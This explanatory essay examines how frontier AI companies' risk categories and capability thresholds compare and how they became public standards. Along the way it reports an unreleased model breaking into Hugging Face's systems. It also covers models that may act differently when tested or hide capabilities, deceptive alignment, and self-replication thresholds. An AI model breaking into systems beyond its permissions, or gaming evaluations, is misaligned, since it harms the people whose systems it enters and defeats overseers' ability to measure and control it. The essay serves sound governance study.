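# How AI risk categories become standards, and whose definitions are adopted

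## What is a risk taxonomy, and how does one become a standard?

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm that an assessment must consider. In artificial intelligence (AI), the most influential lists concern severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. AI companies wrote the earliest of these lists in policies called frontier AI frameworks, which set out how a developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its best models. Governments, the European Union and standards bodies have since adopted some of the companies' categories, reworded others and added their own.

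The choice of categories affects which harms developers test for, because they have limited time to test a model before release and are more likely to spend it on harms that have their own heading.

### An influence campaign under three documents

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy and CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It graded each from low to critical. Persuasion would include a political group using a language model to write thousands of personalised messages meant to turn voters against a candidate. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely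 injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI considers persuasion a poor fit for these criteria and handles it through its usage rules, which forbid political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and its investigations of misuse.

Three months later, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) listed the same kind of harm, "harmful manipulation", as one of its four specified systemic risks. The definition covers strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers who follow the Code must always assess all four risks.

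Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides count harm differently. A threshold set in deaths and dollars will almost always exclude a manipulated election, which may kill no one and whose cost nobody can reliably estimate. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, which easily covers an influence campaign.

OpenAI's decision drew criticism. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response but denied that this excused the company. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a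 belief against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly do severe harm even by OpenAI's measure, so the exclusion is easier to defend for the models of 2025 than for all future models.

This difference affects what a developer has to do. OpenAI measures each tracked capability at every release its framework covers, and it holds back a model that reaches the High level until the safeguards are adequate. It does neither for persuasion, whereas a signatory of the EU Code must analyse the risk of manipulation, set criteria for accepting it, reduce it where it is too high and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators.

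OpenAI therefore has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy the Code and a Californian law. The framework includes harmful manipulation and defines it much as the EU does, but without the word "beliefs". It sets risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control (the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system), but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing beforehand. The argument has some merit, since a manipulation campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition that laboratory tests reproduce badly. Still, listing manipulation as an official risk has so far produced a duty to address it but no measurement of it.

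### Lists, thresholds, scores and incidents

Discussions of AI risk often run together four instruments that do different jobs.

| Instrument | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Kinds of harm to consider | The EU Code's four specified systemic risks |
| Capability threshold | A level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards | OpenAI's High level in biology: real help to novices in creating known threats |
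| Severity score | A number for how serious one particular flaw is | A rating of 9.8 out of 10 under CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws |
| Incident list | Events that have already happened | A report to the EU's AI Office that a model was involved in a death |

A harm can be listed in a risk taxonomy without having a threshold at an AI company. The EU's taxonomy includes influence campaigns, for example, but OpenAI has no threshold for them, though it still investigates actual cases. Nuclear weapons are on nearly every list as the "N" in CBRN, but of the CBRN threats, OpenAI's detailed thresholds cover only biological and chemical ones. The company says this is because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

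Thresholds have the most direct effect on what a developer may do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. If a model reaches the Critical level, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A taxonomy has no such trigger and only lists "cyber" among the things to examine.

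Incident lists cover events that have already happened, and their categories can differ from those used for forecasting. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights within fifteen. These categories are defined by the damage done, whereas "loss of control" describes a way damage might happen. CVE, the public list of known software flaws, is not an incident list in this sense, because it can include flaws that nobody has exploited.

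### Six routes from private list to public rule

A private list spreads most easily by imitation, since anyone can copy a published framework. OpenAI acknowledges in its footnotes that its capability and safeguards reports parallel those of its competitor Anthropic, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for tracking a risk. Companies also copy from regulators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Safety and Security Framework* as a sample policy for an imaginary developer and released it into the public domain. METR drew mainly on a draft of the EU Code and used the Code's four risks as headings. Copying is voluntary, so a developer that ignores its peers' practice faces awkward questions but no formal penalty.

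Companies can also reach an industry agreement through a group such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. OpenAI lists the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use when deciding which capabilities to track. Participation depends on membership. Non-members are free to ignore the agreement, but their reputation may suffer if customers come to expect compliance.

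Officials control the text of government guidance, usually after consulting companies and researchers. The guidance is not legally binding, but it may be a first step towards a formal standard. The UK government, for example, intends to use its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) to help create a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

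Formal standards come from recognised standards bodies. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are the two largest in AI. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and the two bodies run a joint committee on AI. As *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains, both are private institutions that give national delegations equal votes. They work by consensus, led by industry, on subjects their members propose. They typically revise a standard every five years, which is slow for AI, and they sell most of their texts, which keeps many interested people from reading them. A company may ignore a standard until a law refers to it. The incentive is stronger in the EU, where those who follow a harmonised standard, written by European bodies at the Commission's request,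 are presumed to comply with the law.

A code of practice can stand in for such a standard. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies choose whether to sign. Those that decline must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) warned that they may face closer scrutiny. The code is therefore less voluntary than the British guidance.

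The Code also leaves room for private definitions, since it names four risks but lets signatories write their own tiers. In the document OpenAI prepared for regulators, its Tier 2 for CBRN repeats almost word for word the High threshold from its own framework. In that case, the company defined the level at which a risk named by a public authority begins to matter.

A statute binds every company within its scope, including those that had no part in writing it. Anyone may lobby, but only legislators vote, and those who disobey face any penalties the law provides. Statutes have already led OpenAI to work with two definitions of severe harm. Its own framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while its document for regulators also covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

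Formal rights to take part do not give everyone equal influence. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of ISO, the IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that participants need more than expertise and money to prevail. They also need to hear of a proposal early, while its text is still easy to change, and to arrive with an agreed position. European firms had an advantage in ISO and the IEC because their national systems passed information to them and their positions to the international bodies in an orderly way. American firms came from a more fragmented system and more often learned of proposals late. By the same reasoning, AI developers who already had risk categories when officials began drafting should have had a head start. But Büthe and Mattli studied product and accounting standards, so for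 AI this is a hypothesis that still needs to be checked.

### Why early categories may persist

A category may remain influential after the reasons for it have weakened. Economists study this as path dependence, where an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present costs and benefits. Lock-in occurs when a category or scale persists because others have built on it, even if a better one exists.

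The typewriter keyboard is the usual example of how something becomes a standard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced the QWERTY layout to an effort in the 1860s and 1870s to stop typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs without typebars did not need the layout, and the main row on some of them held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. The industry was still converging on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

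David gave three causes. Typists' training had to match the machines, so each was worth more where the other was common (technical interrelatedness). The system became cheaper to use as more people joined it (economies of scale). Typists could not recover the effort of learning a layout (quasi-irreversible investment). Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because changing the keys was cheap and typists could not change their habits.

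In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modeled how chance can decide such a contest. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves with every adoption. For a buyer who prefers A, A is worth a + r × N(A) and B is worth b + r × N(B), where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, r is the benefit each one adds, and a is greater than b. This buyer switches to B once B's lead, N(B) − N(A), exceeds (a − b)/r. If a − b is 10 and r is 1, a lead of 11 is enough. After that, both kinds of buyer choose B, and the lead can only grow. With a different order of arrivals, A would have won. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes that the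 winner need not be the more efficient technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily reverse the result.

Risk categories are more like an organisation's vocabulary than a machine, and *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) extended the argument to vocabularies. Organisations need shared codes to compress information. Learning a code is an investment that cannot be recovered, and David, drawing on the economist Kenneth Arrow, noted that people who specialise in one code become worse at acquiring and passing on information that does not fit it. New procedures must also fit the old ones. An AI developer that has hired biologists, built tests and designed its reports around "CBRN" has made this kind of investment.

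In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that every classification makes some things visible and others hard to see, and that once it is part of everyday forms and procedures, people stop noticing that somebody chose it. The systems they examined included the International Classification of Diseases, the classification of nursing work and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Hospital administrators could easily overlook nursing tasks that had no category. The consequences could be far graver under apartheid, where a person's official category determined where they could live. Their work also considers who is harmed when a classification fits poorly, which the keyboard story leaves out.

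The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the account of lock-in. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reviewed typing experiments and the history of early competition and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining paid for itself within ten days. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) also found that the layout was close to the best solution available to its designers in 1873, though the problem it solved soon passed.

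Liebowitz and Margolis also make a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, that persistence alone proves little. An early choice may last and do no harm, it may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time, or it may be a mistake that people could feasibly have avoided or could still correct. Only the last case, which they call third-degree path dependence, is a real failure, and they consider it rare in markets because anyone who can fix a costly mistake stands to profit.

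That defence carries less weight for official risk categories, because a firm cannot sell a better statute the way it can sell a better keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, conceded that less is known outside markets, and that in law, which relies on precedent, a claim that path dependence is absent needs special argument. However, AI frameworks have so far been easy to edit. OpenAI dropped persuasion in a single revision, and Google DeepMind (2025) amended its framework in April 2026 to add a new kind of capability level.

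### Two tests

The definition of a risk category or scale has become the standard when others must use it, either because a law requires it or because they cannot otherwise show compliance. A resemblance between two documents is not enough to show this, since their writers may have reached the same idea separately. The definition is locked in when it stays in use despite known faults. To meet the objection from Liebowitz and Margolis, evidence of lock-in must include a fault that people recognised and a workable alternative that they could have adopted.

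"Harmful manipulation" passes the first test among signatories of the EU Code, even where little measurement supports it. The category is too recent to be judged by the second test. OpenAI's persuasion category failed the second test because the company removed it as soon as it judged that the category no longer fitted.

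## Where did the AI companies' risk categories and capability levels come from?

Three companies published the first capability-level schemes within eight months of each other. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company promised that once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will not continue without certain protections.

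This form came partly from outside the companies. In its document for regulators, OpenAI credits METR, an evaluation non-profit, with first proposing "Responsible Scaling Policies". Someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies build safeguards faster. A developer that had publicly called a capability unsafe without a particular safeguard would have a strong reason to build that safeguard in time. METR left it to each company to decide which dangers to include.

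### Anthropic and the biosafety levels

Anthropic took its levels from laboratory safety. American guidance sets four biosafety levels for containing microbes. At level 1, staff handle organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, and they need little beyond ordinary good practice. At level 4, they handle agents such as the Ebola virus in airtight cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply.

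The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the same pattern. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that could give some instructions for a biological weapon, but nothing more useful than what a search engine could find. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. An ASL-3 model therefore needed stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

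Biosafety specialists separately sort microbes into risk groups by the disease they cause and laboratories into biosafety levels by the protection they offer. Anthropic at first used one term, "ASL", for both the model and its safeguards. In October 2024 it introduced "Capability Thresholds" to describe what a model could do, and used ASLs only for the protections. The company wanted to match safeguards to particular capabilities instead of whole classes of model, and the change also brought its system closer to how laboratories work.

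The analogy is weaker when it comes to measurement. Laboratory staff usually know which virus they are handling, and specialists can assign its risk group from a record of real infections. An AI developer has to find out what a model can do, and the answer may change when someone finds a better prompt or connects the model to new tools. There is also no long record of AI-assisted attacks to calibrate the levels against.

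### OpenAI's grid and Google DeepMind's critical levels

OpenAI defined four levels for each of its four risks, and the levels for CBRN depended largely on how much skill a would-be attacker still needed. At Medium, a model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. At High, it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a known threat, or help an expert develop a new kind. At Critical, it could enable anyone to create a known threat.

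OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was High or lower. Better safeguards could lower that score, which gave the company a reason to improve them. But the score also depended on how well the safeguards would hold up against determined users.

Google DeepMind (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Its researchers traced the ways a model might contribute to a severe incident, then looked for the minimum capability it would need to do so. They called this minimum a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model would reach the autonomy CCL, for instance, if it could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Biosecurity had one CCL for helping amateurs with known threats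 and another for helping experts with new ones.

Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning" tests to detect when a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The company would then draw up a response from graded sets of security and deployment measures. This left more to the company's judgement than OpenAI's release rule did. Google DeepMind also did not give each model a single overall grade, so a model could be close to a CCL in cybersecurity and far from one in biology.

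### One model and three biological thresholds

All three companies now have a threshold for models that could help relatively unskilled people with biological weapons. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company and threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Main consequence |
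|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Anthropic keeps up or improves its ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before outside release |
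| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale in reference scenarios | Security and deployment measures |

A model could meet one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model can coach a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but can't help spread it. It has probably reached OpenAI's High level, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. It may still be under Anthropic's threshold, which also requires deployment and the potential for catastrophe. A model that helps someone steal and use an existing chemical weapon could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, because only Anthropic's wording includes obtaining a weapon.

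Google DeepMind's threshold also requires an estimate of probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it adds ten expected deaths a year. Whether that counts as "severe scale" depends on the reference scenario and the cutoff the company sets. Two competent evaluators could therefore agree on everything the model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the CCL.

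The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's is the set of tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for its higher biological threshold, but gives no date for the lower one. A fixed date matters because a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might find a small increase every time and never notice that the total had become large.

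The higher thresholds differ more than the lower ones. Anthropic's covers a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. With its help, a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars could design, make and release a new weapon with consequences potentially at least comparable to those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can complete the whole process of making a regulated agent without human intervention. A model connected to an automated laboratory could meet OpenAI's definition by producing a known pathogen, but this would not meet Anthropic's, which requires a new weapon.

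OpenAI must halt development at that point, as with any Critical capability. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends much stricter security for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone.

The gap is even wider in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has High and Critical capability levels but Anthropic's 2026 table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. A model could trigger OpenAI's most serious response for a capability that doesn't meet any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

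### How Anthropic rewrote its levels

Anthropic made the first large revision to its policy in October 2024. The original policy had treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for ASL-3. The company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI research, because such a model might improve its successors faster than anyone could evaluate them.

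Anthropic also stopped relying on tests written in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

In March 2025 the company added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and split its AI research threshold in two. It also dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. The company had introduced the system of levels, but it had concluded that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

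In a smaller change in May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees capable of stealing the model. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing was awkward because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

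Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened.

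Anthropic kept the ASLs only as names for the protections on existing models. For future capabilities, it found lists of required controls too rigid and asked instead what a developer should have to show. The table of thresholds now covers chemical and biological weapons but no longer radiological and nuclear ones. It also includes misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which depends partly on how people use a system. A model with moderate skill at working alone and at subterfuge might reach that threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets.

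Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and become more transparent. The policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed both in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that the company would not fulfil. It also worried that competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

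### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic found its threshold for automated AI research particularly hard to write, and reworded it in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

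"Dramatic acceleration" means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer progressing at twice the normal rate would achieve that in one year. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress.

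Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count AI tools as crossing the threshold if they only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress steady. This applies even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the trend might simply continue. The company wants to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, and acknowledged that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

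On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier judgment was about a single model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

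It is less clear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The company's plans for this threshold include central logs of all critical AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. But elsewhere the policy requires outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it. A forecast about future models does not clearly meet the first condition, so a review might depend on the trust requesting one. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

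### How OpenAI's critical level worked in practice

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and would decide only whether a model had reached High or Critical. OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category, narrowed CBRN to biology and chemistry, and replaced "model autonomy" with AI self-improvement. It put self-replication, hiding capabilities from testers, and nuclear and radiological risks into a set of research categories, which it studies without applying the full system of thresholds. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it made the changes to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most.

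OpenAI also changed its release rule. It had previously refused to release anything above medium risk, but Fortune reported that it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. This made part of OpenAI's policy depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did the same. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticized the company for setting a Critical threshold without working out which safeguards would satisfy it.

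That gap mattered in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. The August warning that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level came later and concerned a different model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation that already met the new security requirements, but delayed much of the rest. Staff isolated risky work from the internet and monitored every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

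On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Less than four weeks had passed since the first warning. The Critical threshold delayed research and led OpenAI to spend more on security, but in practice it was a checkpoint that a model could pass within a month. OpenAI defined many of the requirements only after they were needed, and it judged for itself when it had done enough.

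In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it. Most of it dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of the kind the company had paused. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would require this documentation.

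By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had arranged the safeguards by stage: research, use inside the company, and release. This was a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach, which an unreleased model had caused, because developers can use a list of dangerous subjects to decide what to test for, but not to determine when a model can first do damage.

### Google DeepMind's additions and mergers

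Google DeepMind mostly added to its list of risks. In February 2025 it added deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September it added harmful manipulation. It also sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels (CCLs), which it said was meant to identify the threats that needed the strictest measures. It said it would continue to apply some safeguards before a model reached a CCL.

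Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April 2026 and has Tracked Capability Levels in some domains alongside the Critical Capability Levels. The company also merged the previously separate categories of misalignment and machine-learning research. Combining them makes some sense, because a model that does much of the research has more opportunities to interfere with it. But readers may find it harder to tell whether the company is worried about what the model can do or about what it might try to do.

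*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, described the update as an improvement overall, especially the new levels and a stricter security standard. But it called the governance section thin and criticized the company's continued reliance on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

### How the lists came to resemble each other

Governments encouraged companies to write frameworks before agreeing on what the frameworks should contain. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

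The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own risks and thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and cited the framework it had published five months before Seoul. A company could thus meet an international commitment with an earlier framework whose categories no government had approved.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of twelve companies. All twelve had provisions for accountability and for updating the policy, which require little of a company. Nine described when or how often the company would run evaluations, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests. Tests that don't do this may understate what the model can do.

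Four companies (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) set no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul promise covered development as well as release. This matters because a model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI discovered in 2026.

The companies did not develop their lists independently, so the resemblance between the lists is weak evidence that they contain the right risks. METR helped devise the original idea for these policies and then catalogued the results. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers readers to that catalogue, to the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, and to technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum. However, METR stressed that each policy reflected a distinct approach.

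The Forum published its own report on risk taxonomy and thresholds in June 2025. It focuses on large-scale threats to public safety and national security, a scope that fits biological weapons and cyberattacks well. The Forum's members decide which other risks to include in their frameworks. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk are the clearest example.

These criteria exclude many harms. Biased hiring software doesn't meet them because the harm is old and courts can often provide a remedy. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably build up over years, and governments could in principle repair much of the damage. A chatbot that worsens many users' mental illness might seriously harm each of them without causing the kind of event that the severity test is meant to cover. A company may still deal with such problems through other policies, but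 its framework will not delay a release because of them.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend. Officials might, for example, gradually hand so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. The result might be severe, new and irreversible, yet no test of a single model before release would detect it. The risk would then stay off the list because no test for it existed, and few people would have a reason to develop a test for an unlisted risk. OpenAI's research categories partly address this problem, since the company can study a risk before setting a threshold for it.

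A framework can also cover an excluded harm indirectly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power, which would be very hard to measure directly. The company measures the pace of research instead.

### The case for common risk tiers

Any system of capability levels depends on tests, and a test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. Someone with more time or better tools may get it to do more. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a safety margin a company should leave below a threshold. A further difficulty in 2026 was that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may do this more often than it believes and might have stronger covert capabilities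 than it thinks.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative have argued for common tiers to replace the separate scales. In the 2025 memo *Risk Tiers*, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for a shared standard, which they acknowledged would need more work to complete. Common tiers are appealing because, as the biological thresholds above show, an official who hears that one company's model is at "High" and another's is below its "CCL" cannot tell which is more dangerous.

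A tier based on risk would also depend on more than capability. If two models can give the same help with a pathogen, but one is available to anyone and the other only to a few company-vetted hospital researchers, the first poses more risk. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a similar point in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), but warned that estimates of the actual risk are unreliable. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

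The companies keep their own schemes mainly because they are still learning. OpenAI called its first framework a "living document". In 2026, Anthropic said it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It acknowledged that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In the long run it would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate.

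This is a better argument against common tests than against common definitions. Companies could agree that the ability to help a science graduate make and release a known pathogen counts as a dangerous capability, and still test for it in different ways. Anthropic would benefit from such an agreement. It has promised to delay its most capable models if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched, but to apply that rule it must first judge which of their models are comparable to its own.

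However, standardising too soon is risky. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice in five months because it kept finding cases the definition handled badly. If ISO had adopted the February 2026 wording, its usual five-year cycle could have kept those faults in place until 2031. Common tiers would need a much faster way to correct mistakes, at least for the capabilities developers understand least.

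## Which risks have governments and legislators named?

The US government's broadest list of AI risks covers far more than any company's framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance, published the list in July 2024. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines twelve risks. NIST wrote the profile under a 2023 executive order by President Biden and consulted a public working group.

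Six months later, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, issued the second draft of narrower guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The guidance covers only the deliberate use of a model to harm public safety or national security. It gives examples of misuse rather than a complete list, and they include few of the twelve risks.

| Risk in the 2024 profile | What it covers | Among the examples in the misuse guidance? |
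|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for weapons | Yes |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence | No |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime | In part |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | No |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy computing | No |
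| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups, outputs that are too alike | No |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI, emotional entanglement with it, or undue aversion to it | No |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns | No |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems | Yes, for cyberattacks |
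| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | No |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent | Yes |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable data and components, poorly vetted suppliers | No |

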